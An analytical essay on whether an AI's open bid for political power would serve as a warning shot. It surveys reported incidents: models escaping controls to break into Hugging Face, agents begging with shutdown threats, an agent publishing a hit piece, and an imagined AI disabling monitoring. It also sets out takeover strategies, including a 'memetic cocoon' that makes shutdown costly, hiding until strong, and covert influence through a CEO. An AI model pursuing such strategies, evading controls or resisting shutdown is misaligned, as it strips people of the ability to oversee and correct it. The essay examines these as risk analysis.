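# Would an AI's Open Bid for Political Power Serve as a Warning Shot?

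## What an open bid would be, and what counts as a warning shot

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems increasingly act on the internet without a person guiding each step. Some researchers fear that such a system could one day take over decisions that people now make, and they often picture this happening by stealth or by force. An AI system could also bid for power openly, by announcing that it is an AI and that it seeks to govern, and inviting people to let it. People who think about AI risk disagree over what would happen next.

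Some people expect that an AI openly asking to rule would be such a clear sign of danger that alarmed voters and politicians would rein in AI development while they still could. *Warning shots*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, gives the reasoning behind this sort of optimism. With most past risks, politicians could afford to wait for a disaster because their own lives were not clearly in danger. AI threatens powerful people too, and once they understand that, they should treat it as seriously as a possible war with a rival state. Governments saw what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one. The post is about AI risk in general, not an AI running for office, but the argument carries over fairly well, because even a politician who ignores every other warning would probably notice an AI competing for their job.

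The other camp expects the public to shrug, or even applaud. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to a book that argues against building superintelligent AI, predicts a shrug. Around 2010, people used to argue that the world would surely take notice if anyone caught an AI lying to its creators or trying to escape. Models have since done both in laboratory tests, and by August 2025 the reaction amounted to "a collective shrug". A 2024 mayoral campaign in Cheyenne, Wyoming, suggests why some people might applaud. Victor Miller, a library worker, ran on a promise to let a chatbot, VIC, make the decisions. His pitch, as Fortune (2024) reported it, was that it was time to get past "human bias and self-interest" in public office. Miller lost, but plenty of people who would never vote for a chatbot share his complaint about human officials.

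A person can hold both views at once. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on an effective altruism discussion forum, says its writer had long counted on politicians to crack down on AI companies once the danger became real. The writer still half expects this, but finds that society is "mostly not waking up".

### Three questions about any bid

An open bid is a public attempt by an AI system to gain office or governing authority, in which it declares both that it is an AI and what its aim is. Cases differ in whether the AI or a person starts the bid, whether the public knows about the AI's involvement and aim, and how much authority is at stake, from giving advice to holding a title to making binding decisions. If the AI's role or aim stays hidden, the case is covert influence rather than an open bid, however much power changes hands.

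The mildest example is the United Arab Emirates' National Artificial Intelligence System. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces government reshuffle*, from January 2026 the system would be an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal entities and government companies, analysing decisions in real time and giving technical advice.

| Kind of case | Example | Who starts it | AI and aim declared? | Authority |
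|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | The UAE's cabinet system, 2026 | The government | Yes | Advice |
| Conferred office | Albania's AI minister, Diella, 2025 | The government | Yes | A title |
| Human-fronted bid | Miller and VIC, Cheyenne, 2024 | A person | Yes | A mayor's decisions, through Miller |
| Bid the AI itself starts | None on record | The AI system | Yes | Possibly binding decisions |

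In the UAE, Albania and Cheyenne, people chose to bring the AI in, and they can presumably choose to remove it. People would not have that reassurance if an AI started its own bid. These cases still bear on how the public would receive such a bid, because of normalization, in which something once alarming comes to seem ordinary. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the term "frog boiling" for much the same thing, where people fail to notice an event or its implications because they have gradually got used to a new normal. People in a country that has had an AI in its cabinet for five years may see an AI's request for votes as just another step.

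### Has an AI system ever started one?

As of early December 2026, no AI system is on record as having made an open bid for power on its own initiative.

The nearest thing to an open bid is Claude2028, a campaign for the US presidency in the name of Anthropic's AI model Claude. In *The AI candidate running for the White House*, Muir describes receiving an unprompted email from Claude2028 and tracing the campaign to Jenny Nicholson, a former advertising creative who works in AI. Nicholson had joked to Claude about getting a "Claude for President" sticker. Within an hour, the model had drafted campaign principles and built a website on its own. It then answered its own email, posted to the site, picked journalists to contact, and drew some 40 people into a chat server. Someone created a cryptocurrency in its honour, and another person lost $7,000 on it.

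Claude2028 easily meets the criteria for identity, aim and authority, because it declared itself an AI and named the highest office in the country. It falls short on who started the campaign. A person's joke prompted it, and the platform reflected the instructions and liberal-leaning principles that Nicholson gives to each new AI instance. The model also wrote that it was running "not because it thinks it should be president" but because somebody had to say these things. Muir judged the campaign a thought experiment or performance piece, which seems right. Still, one offhand remark and a standing set of preferences were enough to produce weeks of campaigning.

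Other possible cases fall further short of an open bid. In early 2026, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) proclaimed a "Claw Republic" on Moltbook, a social network for such agents. The republic claimed to govern agents, not people, and Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, which quotes the proclamation, cautions that a person may have prompted any particularly interesting post. The Bogotá Post's *Gaitana IA* covers a candidacy in Colombia's March 2026 elections, but people led that project. In September, *AI Is Now Running a Super PAC* (Griffiths, 2026) described an AI-run political fund that aims to sway US Senate races but seeks no office for the AI. Anthropic's agents tried on their own to get into government websites and filled out visa applications, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026),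 but they did not ask for any authority.

Moltbook also shows how hard it can be to establish who started something. Anyone with the right access key could post there in an agent's name. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) used the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting on their own from agents prompted by people. Agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework, wake up on a regular cycle, so their own posts arrive at regular intervals, while human prompting disrupts that pattern. Li concluded that people had overwhelmingly driven the viral stories about agents founding religions and declaring hostility to humanity. If an AI did launch a bid of its own, people would very likely argue first over whose idea it was, and those who preferred not to worry could cite Moltbook as a precedent.

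### Misalignment, and what agents can already do

Claude2028 inherited its values from a well-meaning person. Researchers worry more about a bid by a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers and the public did not intend. An AI can become misaligned because developers train it by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and the goals it learns may differ from the ones they had in mind. In July 2026, during security tests, OpenAI's models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that these actions were misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* interprets the AI as seeking the answer to a test problem by means its makers had not intended.

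Breaking into a server to pass a test is very different from seeking office. The two could be linked if, as Astral Codex Ten suggests, training for success also produces a drive to gain whatever makes success easier in general, since political authority makes many things easier. But an open bid is not a reliable sign of misalignment. A well-behaved AI might run for president because of a user's joke, and a misaligned one might keep quiet. The public could not tell from a campaign website alone whether the AI behind it was misaligned.

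None of this needs far-future technology. AI agents already apply for positions, raise money and attack critics, which make up a fair share of an election campaign. In March, Axios reported on one agent in *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs* (2026). By September, agents were asking strangers for $20 and warning that they would be shut down without it, sometimes while pretending to be children, according to Tangermann's *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (2026). Tom's Hardware reported in *Rogue OpenClaw AI agent wrote and published hit piece* that another agent had published an attack on a volunteer software developer who rejected its code, then apologised.

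### When an event counts as a warning shot

A warning shot is an event short of catastrophe that reveals a danger and leads to effective action while action is still possible. The EA Forum's topic page instead reserves the term for a global catastrophe that makes people take later, larger ones more seriously. It uses "warning sign" for anything that raises concern, and "fire alarm" for a sign that creates common knowledge of the danger, so that everybody knows that everybody else knows. By these definitions, an AI's campaign launch could never be a warning shot, but it might be a good fire alarm because it is meant to attract publicity. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* doesn't require a catastrophe and makes a warning shot's success depend on effective action, which is a more useful test for a bid that might hurt nobody.

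The essayist Gwern thinks the idea of a warning shot is circular. People say they will believe in a risk once they see a warning shot, but an event only counts as one if it convinces them. This is a fair criticism of people who use the phrase to put off thinking. The objection is weaker if we separate what an open bid would reveal from how people would respond. We can look for evidence on both questions before a bid happens.

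The response matters because fear can be intense and still change nothing. Suppose an AI announced a run for the Senate and a horrified Congress banned AI candidates within a month. Companies would still train more capable systems exactly as before.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a more formal reason for doubt, from a model of developers racing to build AI that matches people in all areas. In simplified form, let the winner's prize be W, the runner-up's prize S, and the expected loss from a disaster D, which both bear equally. Winning is worth W − D and coming second is worth S − D, so the advantage of winning is W − S, regardless of D. A frightening event may persuade both developers that D is larger than they thought, but it gives neither a reason to slow down. If each believes its own system is safer than its rival's, the event can even make them speed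 up, because losing the race now looks worse.

This holds only while the developers' choice is between leading and following. Governments can add another option by making developers liable for harm or by taking away much of the winner's prize, and in the model a warning shot can work if it is severe enough to bring about such measures. So alarm has to reach people who can change the rules of the race, such as voters and legislators. An open bid has an advantage here because the AI would be addressing them.

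In the summer of 2026, the Hugging Face break-in prompted more alarm than restraint. In July the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, called it a warning shot and urged action "while the warning shots are still just warnings" (CNAS, 2026). That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington to push for a speedy rollout of the company's latest model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

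A warning shot must also come early enough for people to act before the point of no return, after which they can no longer take authority back from AI systems. People may not notice when that point passes. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), another think tank, has proposed five levels of severity for losing control of AI. IST's *Q&A* (2026) separates levels three and four by whether people can still reverse what is happening. IST's researchers expect control to slip away gradually, and consider the loss most dangerous when it is too slow for anyone to see.

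An open bid for power may work as a warning only if the AI making it is neither too weak nor too powerful. People can easily refuse a weak system that asks for power, but they can also laugh it off. They might take a system that already runs much of an economy more seriously, but by then refusing might no longer be practical. *If Anyone Builds It* takes the bleakest view, that a superintelligence would give no warning, so any useful scare must come from a much weaker AI and may teach people little about stronger ones. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

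### Why the evidence is indirect

No AI has started an open bid for power, so every forecast of the public's response relies on indirect evidence. Strategic arguments about whether a misaligned AI would bid openly depend on assumptions about its goals and its chances of success. Published criteria for warning shots provide a checklist, but their creators have applied it to pandemics, weapons and cyberattacks, not to elections. History offers examples of disasters that did or did not lead to reform, and of elected leaders who took power gradually, but all those leaders were human.

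Surveys and experiments measure what people say, or what they do in small trials, when little is at stake. The AI candidacies and Albania's AI minister involve real voters and a real government, but people were behind the AI each time, so the reactions show how the public responds to a novelty it can switch off. The reactions of 2026 come from politicians and companies facing AI systems that had acted against their makers' intentions. Those incidents were mostly break-ins, though, and break-ins frighten people for reasons that might not apply to a polite request for their vote.

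## Would a misaligned AI choose to bid in the open?

Much writing about dangerous AI assumes that a misaligned AI would not bid for power openly. If its developers noticed that it had goals they rejected, they could retrain it or switch it off, so it has a reason to hide those goals. It would therefore behave well while it was weak and reveal what it wanted only when nobody could stop it, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the treacherous turn. If every misaligned AI reasoned this way, the public would never see an open bid while it was still easy to refuse.

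That reasoning applies only to some AIs. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, a post on the EA Forum, describes the motives an AI would need in order to seek takeover rationally. One condition is consequentialism, meaning that at least some of the AI's motives aim at particular outcomes in the world. An AI without such aims has no long-term plan that publicity could ruin. It might well run in the open, as Claude2028 did, but people would learn little from its bid about how a more calculating system would behave. The question is harder for an AI that cares about outcomes and thinks ahead.

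### The case for going public early

In *Partial value takeover without world takeover* (2024), the AI researcher Katja Grace argues that even a calculating AI may do better by speaking up. She asks readers to imagine waking up as a new entity with unusual values, cleverer and more eloquent than most people but unable to conquer the world. The entity could pretend to be normal and bet on becoming all-powerful later, or it could write essays and make videos.

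People's surface tastes change all the time, even if their deepest values stay the same. The same person might want a big communal house in one era and a quiet condo in another. An AI with odd tastes can try to shift people's tastes toward its own. In Grace's example, an AI that wants red vertical stripes to appear near the letter X could design a flag with that pattern and attach it to a cause people already like. A chatbot that talks to billions of people a day has far more reach than any human enthusiast.

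Grace's other point is that taking over the whole world differs only in degree from taking over a bit of it, though people often reason as if it differed in kind. Suppose an AI that hides has a 1% chance of eventually controlling everything, which gives it 1% of the future on average. An AI that openly wins 1% of the world's influence today might expect about the same, since it could later lose that share or build on it. If the hiding AI's chance of total control is well below 1%, hiding is the worse bet.

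An AI's choice would depend partly on its attitude to risk. An AI that would be satisfied with a modest share has good reason to take the sure thing. One that always wants more might stake everything on a 0.1% chance if the prize were large enough. But AIs that gamble this way tend to lose everything. An AI that keeps taking double-or-nothing bets with a 51% chance of winning has roughly a 0.1% chance of surviving ten in a row, so the AIs that last would mostly be the cautious ones.

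If Grace is right, people should get some warning, because AIs that promote their values in public are much easier to spot than AIs lying in wait. But the argument also implies that powerful attempts to change what people value could begin long before anyone worries about takeover, and in the worst case people would lose nearly everything they care about without one. The commenter OscarD replied that the danger depends on how "grabby" the AI's values are. Red stripes would hardly burden people, but an AI that wanted everybody to spend all day painting them would be a serious problem.

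Grace offers the argument as "just a thought", and it supports a prediction of open bids less well than it first seems to. Some of the methods Grace lists are open, such as writing a blog post, but others are covert, such as a chatbot quietly taking its own values for granted in conversation. An AI also doesn't need political office to spread stripes. Office becomes attractive when the AI wants something only a government can provide, like legal protection from being switched off. Even a scheming AI could campaign openly, building a public following now to use in a takeover later.

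### Training, trade and time

Grace's argument does suggest one hopeful sequence. A system well short of superintelligence, with millions of customers who are easy to influence, seeks a small share of power because it cannot get all of it. It succeeds for a while, but then someone catches it, and the scare helps people get better organized.

Developers might unintentionally prevent the later steps of that sequence, because they can train against each unwanted motive an AI shows and have strong commercial reasons to do so. AIs that show their motives while weak lose their influence. The AIs that keep their motives are those that developers never catch or that are already strong enough to resist retraining. That leaves no AIs in Grace's middle group, which are strong enough to sway people but too weak to take over. Training against clumsy persuasion could also leave subtler persuasion in place,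 if the AI learns which methods people notice. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes a similar process in an imagined AI, Alex, which wants things that are easy to provide, such as approval and continued existence. Alex sometimes disables monitoring to hide flaws in its work, and when developers punish the cases they catch, they change which kind of Alex training produces.

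There is good reason to doubt that weak early bids will keep arriving steadily. The better a company is at stopping them, the more capable an AI has to be to get past it, and the more likely that AI's attempt is to succeed. But the company has to catch the behaviour in the laboratory, and companies sometimes miss it. OpenAI, for example, failed to prevent the Hugging Face break-in despite having every incentive to do so.

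An AI might also be able to buy much of what it wants. People gain control of small parts of the world every day by earning income and buying property, and this isn't considered a takeover. A very skilled AI could grow very rich in the same way. In the extreme case, AIs would own 99.999% of all wealth and still not steal the remaining 0.001% from people, because doing so would require coordination and perhaps a fight, for very little gain.

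There are two good replies to this. First, even if people's small share of wealth were not worth seizing, an AI could have reason to eliminate it for safety, since its owners might fight back. Second, people live on top of vast amounts of raw material, which a sufficiently advanced AI might value more than anything they could sell it. Conquest brings poor returns today partly because war destroys the infrastructure and kills the skilled workers that make a country valuable. Those losses would matter less to an AI that could rebuild quickly and copy its best workers.

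Those replies mostly concern a more distant future. In the near term, trade looks like an easier path to power than force or an election, and it would serve as a poor warning. A rich AI could buy companies and fund candidates, as rich people do, without ever having to ask the public for anything.

Timing may matter more than any of this. An AI able to run its own campaign and make its own money could probably also speed up AI research a great deal. If so, much stronger systems would soon follow, and the period in which Grace's middling AIs might bid for influence could last only months. That may leave time for one or two open bids, but little time to learn from them.

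### Supporters first, authority later

An AI might also go public in stages, winning people's affection first and asking for authority much later. A scenario from late 2025 calls this building a "memetic cocoon", because ideas spread from person to person and the people who hold them protect the AI while it grows.

The scenario assumes that the AI can plan far ahead and shape beliefs on a large scale, and that its company lets it talk to huge numbers of people. It also assumes that the AI cannot seize physical infrastructure without an unacceptable risk that somebody notices and shuts it down. The AI needs so much computing power that it can run only in a handful of data centres, so it cannot escape by copying itself elsewhere. It also has no quick way to make itself much smarter.

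An AI in that position should not start with physical power. People would notice a robot workforce before it was large enough to defend itself, and nobody would let an AI build a drone factory. Words and pictures cost far less than machines, but winning over a few executives at its own company would not be enough, because legislators, an angry public or a foreign government could still force a shutdown. So the AI tries to make its shutdown painful for as many people as possible. It needs a broad following to do that, because the rest of society can dismiss a small band of fanatics.

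At first, the AI makes its grander statements half in jest. As long as they are funny and nobody can be sure it means them, its company can treat them as an odd but effective way to keep customers engaged, even if some employees are horrified. Later, the AI gains sincere followers, who form a movement that looks like any other human interest group. Other people come to depend on the movement's goods and services, and eventually it has political representatives. The AI starts openly building infrastructure only after all this has happened. By then, a government could stop it only by ruining the lives of people who seem prosperous and happy.

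The AI's request for authority would be open, but it would come too late to be much use as a warning. A warning would be more useful during the joking phase, when the evidence is most ambiguous. A real cocoon might look much like Claude2028 in its first month, and people who had laughed off many harmless AI candidates would probably laugh off a dangerous one. A mild form of the protective attachment already exists. When OpenAI withdrew the chatbot model GPT-4o, devoted users demanded it back, which could have happened without the model planning it.

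One weakness of the scenario is that an AI must be able to sway a population long before it can seize infrastructure or improve itself unaided. There is surely some gap between these abilities, because a few human leaders have remade whole nations' beliefs and no human could hack the world's infrastructure, but nobody knows how long the gap would last. Another weakness is that outreach is risky for the AI, since people who understand how movements spread might stop this one early. However, a movement can grow by steps that each look harmless, and the people best able to shut the AI down may be making money from it.

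The hardest assumption to defend seems to be that one AI, or very few, would be far ahead of the rest. Several companies compete with models of similar strength. If many groups could each build an AI capable of takeover, at least one of those AIs would probably try a faster method than spending years on public relations.

### Which bids would people get to see?

If some AIs weigh an open bid against waiting, the bids that take place will be a skewed sample. A toy calculation with invented numbers can show this.

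Suppose an open bid is worth 1 to the AI if it succeeds and 0 if people defeat it, and that they defeat it with probability *b*. The bid's expected value is then 1 − *b*. Waiting is worth *s*, including whatever the AI expects to gain by hiding, trading or building support. The AI therefore bids only if 1 − *b* > *s*.

If *s* is 0.4, an AI bids only when *b* is below 0.6. Suppose 100 AIs in different circumstances have values of *b* spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each AI knows its own *b*. Sixty of them bid. Their *b* averages 0.3, so people defeat 18 of the 60 bids, or 30%. If all 100 AIs had bid, people would have defeated 50. The other 32 defeats never happen because the 40 AIs most likely to be defeated know their risk and stay quiet.

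Anyone who judged the public by the recorded bids would conclude that it gives in 70% of the time, when it would have given in only 50% of the time. An absence of bids is also hard to interpret. It could mean that a country's AIs have no ambitions, or that its citizens would refuse every AI candidate and calculating AIs therefore don't bid.

| Assumption | Bids per 100 AIs | Bids that people defeat | Share defeated |
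|---|---|---|---|
| Every AI bids regardless | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| AIs judge *b* correctly, *s* = 0.4 | 60 | 18 | 30% |
| AIs think *b* is 0.2 lower than it is, *s* = 0.4 | 80 | 32 | 40% |
| Waiting is worth little, *s* = 0.1 | 90 | 40.5 | 45% |
| Waiting is worth a lot, *s* = 0.8 | 20 | 2 | 10% |
| A defeated bid still pays 0.2, *s* = 0.4 | 75 | 28 | 37.5% |

Overconfident AIs are useful for warning because they make losing bids that an AI with better judgment would avoid. This is true even if AIs' errors cancel out on average. Suppose half the AIs think *b* is 0.2 lower than it really is and the other half think it is 0.2 higher. Sixty still bid and people defeat 20, but 16 of those 20 come from the overconfident half. This is a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of auctions to go to whoever has most overestimated the prize. But an AI that badly misjudges its chances is probably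 less capable in other ways, so the public would form its picture of AI ambition from the least capable examples.

AIs with little to gain by waiting also produce more defeats. A model that its developer plans to replace next month has an *s* close to 0, so it loses little by bidding. Developers could raise *s* by giving AIs things they want that take few resources to provide, as *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes. At *s* = 0.8, only 20 AIs bid and 18 succeed, compared with 42 successes at *s* = 0.4. That is a large gain in safety, but people defeat only two bids, so they learn less from experience about the AIs they face.

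Competition among AIs has mixed effects. An AI that fears a rival will take power first has less reason to wait, which lowers *s*. More AIs also means more chances for people to see a defeat. If ten AIs faced the choice independently at *s* = 0.4, the probability of at least one defeated bid would be about 86%. But the first bid would still succeed 70% of the time, and after a success there might be no second bid. The ten would also not be independent, because they would all face much the same public. One defeat could put that public on guard and deter the other nine from bidding openly.

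The last row of the table accounts for Grace's point that partial success counts. If a losing campaign still wins an AI some followers, bidding can be worthwhile even when the AI is less likely to win, so people see more failed bids.

The memetic cocoon has the opposite effect, because it makes waiting more valuable. Say an AI would face *b* = 0.7 if it bid today but could lower it to 0.2 by gathering support first. Bidding now is worth 0.3, and bidding later is worth 0.8 times the chance that nobody retrains or replaces the AI in the meantime. It should wait unless it thinks the chance of being retrained or replaced first is above 62.5%. Close monitoring and frequent replacement would therefore make some bids happen earlier, when people can still defeat them.

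Defeating a bid is easier than getting a warning shot from it. Even so, on these assumptions, an open bid from a capable, well-informed AI is bad news in itself because it suggests that the AI expects to win.

### Power that no AI asks for

People might also hand decisions over to AIs before any AI has to choose between bidding for power and waiting, and this could happen even if no AI wants power. In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues named this process gradual disempowerment. They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because of votes and laws, but also because they have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Each time an AI does a job more cheaply, the institution needs people slightly less, and people lose some leverage over it. An organisation that refuses to switch to AI falls behind its rivals. The losses compound as AI-run businesses grow and gain more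 influence over the laws that limit them.

Sam Altman described a political version at a Federal Reserve event on 22 July 2025. According to a column in The Washington Times (2025), he listed three frightening ways AI could go wrong. The first two were a malicious person using AI and a rogue AI seizing control. In the third, he said, "the models kind of accidentally take over the world" as society comes to rely on systems it cannot understand, without malice on anyone's part. Altman asked what would happen if AI became so smart that the US president could not do better than follow its recommendation. Following it might be the right decision each time, but society would still have handed a large part of its decision-making to AI.

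A small example came within weeks, when Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said he quite often used AI tools for a second opinion, and critics objected that they "didn't vote for ChatGPT". The same month, as The Washington Times noted, OpenAI offered US federal agencies its business version of ChatGPT for $1 for a year. Seeking a second opinion is very different from taking orders, and every prime minister has unelected advisers. But the critics could object only because Kristersson had mentioned his use of AI in an interview. If a minister followed an AI's advice every day without telling anyone, critics would have nothing to react to.

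Drift has no clear starting point, so its signs would be undramatic. Useful signs to track would include how often officials overrule an AI's recommendations and whether a ministry could still do its job if the system went offline for a week. Few people would protest over findings like these. Drift also makes an informative open bid less likely. An AI whose influence is already growing would gain little from bidding openly, and if it did ask for formal authority, people who already followed its advice might see no reason to refuse.

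A human leader can also take power with an AI's help. Kastner (2025) describes one such case in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The scenario assumes that developers can give AIs the goals they intend, that nobody can reliably check what goals an AI has, and that one company is well ahead. Its chief executive wants power and secretly makes the company's AIs loyal to him. If AI does not take over on its own, the group's members estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive will use it to become dictator.

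In the scenario, the AI writes the man's speeches and advises him on what to post and how to dress. It helps every ambitious person this way, but it helps him and his allies better. An ally wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. The man then replaces the other advisers with loyalists one by one, until the president has only formal authority. The public slowly gets used to this, as his dominance becomes "a joke, then a meme, then a fait accompli".

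Kastner dropped a military coup from an earlier draft because an AI able to defeat the human military with robots could probably manage something less heavy-handed. The same reasoning counts against open bids. An AI with the political skill to win an election under its own name could probably get further, with less resistance, behind a person whom voters already admire. Kastner adds that the chief executive has to start out with power and prestige, so not every AI would have a suitable partner.

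One reader of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that slightly biased media and a little sabotage of rivals could make anyone a dictator. The reader found the story more plausible after learning that its AI is meant to be wildly superhuman at politics, but still had the same doubt about weaker systems. Kastner tentatively thinks that an AI only as good as the best human politicians might have a real chance if it also knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence over them. They disagree about how much an AI gains from better persuasion once it is already very persuasive.

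The AI in this scenario is loyal, but the AI Futures Project points out that a misaligned AI that was using the chief executive and planning to turn on him later would look basically identical from the outside. Victor Miller told voters in Cheyenne that a chatbot would make his decisions. In this scenario, voters would instead see an impressive man doing well, and any alarm would be about him rather than the AI. His opponents would call him a threat to democracy, as opponents of popular politicians often do.

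The AI Futures Project thinks a government that took the danger seriously could prevent this, and more easily than it could prevent misalignment. The government could start with rules that let officials and the public see what goes on inside AI companies. In the scenario, the government does set up an oversight committee, but by then the AIs have been loyal to the chief executive for a few months.

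## The tests a warning shot has to pass, applied to an open bid

An AI might bid openly for power because it is overconfident, has little to lose or wants something only a government can grant. Whatever its reason, the bid may not warn anyone. A 2026 framework lists eight conditions that an event must meet before it can lead to effective action against the risk from superintelligent AI. Its creators already favour an immediate halt to frontier AI development, and they wrote it for people who would rather wait for more evidence.

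The event has to be likely enough to happen, and timely, so that people can still prevent the worst afterwards. It has to be visceral, meaning that people notice and feel it. It should be sudden, because people adjust to things that arrive slowly, and unexpected, because people rarely rethink their beliefs over something they fully predicted. People have to attribute it to AI, whether or not AI was responsible. It has to cause backlash against further AI development rather than enthusiasm for it. A policy response also has to be available, with well-placed people to argue for it, since governments in a crisis often adopt whatever is ready and looks easy.

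The creators applied all but the last condition to pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, and found problems with each. A pandemic engineered with AI's help would be visceral and sudden. But nobody has settled where COVID-19 came from, and showing that AI helped design a virus would be even harder. The AI company could search its records for incriminating chats, but it might not have kept them, and a careful attacker could split the questions among several accounts and models. AI would probably also help with the emergency response, so people could cite the pandemic as a reason to build more AI.

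Military uses of AI have different problems as warning shots. Maven, a US military system that uses AI to find targets, dates from 2017 and has an estimated 80,000 users. Few outsiders see it at work, and commanders have good reason to want more of it. Footage of an armed robot hunting a person would be frightening, but Ukraine has already captured a position using only unmanned machines, and people who see robots destroyed in place of soldiers may want their own army to buy them. An AI cyberattack on a pipeline would disrupt daily life, but the most likely response would be to use more AI for defense.

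Backlash is a weak point in all three groups. The paper concludes that, quite plausibly, no warning shot will ever bring an appropriate response, so nobody should wait for one. It also lists sixteen other candidates, from a stock market crash to an AI that escapes and supports itself, but doesn't include an AI asking for votes.

### What an open bid has going for it

An open bid does better than a pandemic on attribution because the candidate declares that it is an AI, so nobody has to sequence a virus or search chat records to find out. Voters who accept that an AI is running could still dispute whether it chose to, and a similar dispute arose over the agents on Moltbook. People could also blame the wrong people or organizations. One worry raised in the framework is that people who see police robots will blame the police or the manufacturer rather than AI development. Similarly, people who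 see an AI candidate might blame whoever set up the account.

How likely an open bid is depends on which kind of AI has to make it. Claude2028 started from one joke, so some sort of self-started campaign seems plausible. According to one essay, flawed AIs can be expected to attack before they are ready and scare people into cooperating, which would ruin the chances of cleverer AIs that were waiting for a better moment. The essay's point that highly intelligent humans do foolish things too is a fair reason to expect some early bids.

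An early bid would also be timely, and it would leave governments free to respond, whereas a severe pandemic could overwhelm them with emergencies while AI development continued at almost the same pace. But if an AI announced a run for the US presidency in early 2027, Americans would not vote until November 2028, and companies would train several newer generations of models in the meantime. The alarm would therefore have to come at the launch, but politicians might prefer to wait and see whether the candidate gained support.

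The visceral test is harder to pass because a campaign launch hurts nobody. Attacks on Ukraine's power grid in 2015 and 2016 were more sophisticated than the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a US fuel supplier. But the Ukrainian power cuts lasted only hours and made little impression outside the security world, while the pipeline attack left American drivers queuing for petrol. If a warning shot has to disrupt daily life, a website with a manifesto would fail the test.

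Some people do react strongly to AI even when it hasn't disrupted anything. The founder of PauseAI US, which campaigns to pause frontier AI development, quit her job in a different field after seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation, and started the group within months. An AI calmly out-arguing a president on live television might affect many more people that way, though a chatbot's press release probably wouldn't.

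### How many steps came first

The same AI could make the same bid in two countries and get different reactions. In one, no AI has ever held a public post. In the other, ministers have consulted AI advisers for years, several human candidates have promised to follow a chatbot's decisions, and one of them has won. The AI now proposes to govern without the human. People in the first country might talk about little else for a month, while many in the second would consider the bid overdue.

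Armed robots have already followed the second pattern. Police forces used drones to drop tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, which caused regional outrage but no lasting response. Coverage of robotic assaults in Ukraine now reads like defence-industry news.

Odd behaviour by chatbots also loses its novelty quickly. In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, Gwern recalls how Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, threatened to kill users or report them to the police. People found this hilarious because they knew Sydney could do neither, and some set its outbursts to music. When similar personas later turned up in other models, hardly anyone cared. Gwern compares early AI misbehaviour to a small child coldly threatening to kill you. The threat is funny mainly because people expect the child to become a decent adult, but they have no comparable grounds to expect an AI to turn out well.

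Small steps could also have the opposite effect. If an AI adviser got a minister into a serious scandal, voters would probably be more alarmed by an AI candidate afterwards. In the second country, a person started every earlier case, so citizens who have learned to ask who is behind a campaign could still be shocked by one that no person started.

### A candidate people might like

Backlash is the hardest test for an open bid to pass because a candidate, unlike a virus, can offer voters something in return. An AI can promise to read every letter, take no bribes and explain every decision, which may attract voters who are sick of politicians. Even if the AI loses, it will have introduced many people to the idea of an AI holding political power.

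Hostility to the candidate may not extend to AI in general either. Claude2028's platform leaned liberal, so a real campaign like it would probably annoy conservatives more than liberals. Conservatives might respond by demanding their own AI candidate. Both sides would then be angry and asking companies for more capable systems. The framework makes a similar prediction about military affairs, where a rival's progress tends to make a government want to get ahead rather than impose limits on everyone.

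An AI candidate could provoke a backlash because officeholders, their staff and everyone who hopes to succeed them would have reason to object to being replaced, and officeholders also write the laws. A newsletter writer makes a similar argument, that politicians will act on AI without a disaster because their own lives are at stake. He argues that a single AI incident could kill everyone, and that nobody can count on a smaller one happening first. He adds that concern has grown very fast since the start of 2026 and that job losses might create political will on their own. He thinks most people are inattentive or misled rather than indifferent.

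One reader replied that people mostly change such beliefs because of something visceral, and seldom because of an abstract prediction. The reader thought a vivid fictional scenario might work as well as a real event. An open bid could help under either theory, since it would be both vivid and real. But self-interested politicians may do no more than ban AI candidates, which would protect their seats without protecting their lives.

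A ban on AI candidates is also ready and looks easy, while the harder policies are less developed. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort on pacing automated AI development. They wanted it to "develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", so those tools evidently need more work. A ban could still be a first step, because if people then stood for office and promised to obey an AI, legislators would see that the ban had failed and might consider regulating how AI is developed.

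The table gives observations that would favour each side if a bid took place.

| Test | Evidence for a warning shot | Evidence for a shrug or a welcome |
|---|---|---|
| Likely and timely | An AI bids while its developer can still retrain or withdraw it | Capable AIs gain influence through trade, advice or hidden persuasion |
| Attributed to AI | Logs show that no person prompted the campaign | Investigators trace it to a prankster, or never agree |
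| Visceral | People who never follow AI news are still discussing it a month later | Coverage moves quickly to the humour pages |
| Sudden | No AI has held a public post in that country | The same AI already advises ministers |
| Unexpected | Prominent sceptics say they have changed their minds | Commentators call it the obvious next step |
| Backlash | Protesters demand limits on training new models | Rival parties look for an AI of their own |
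| Response available | Legislators pass a bill on AI development drafted before the bid | Legislators ban AI candidates and move on |

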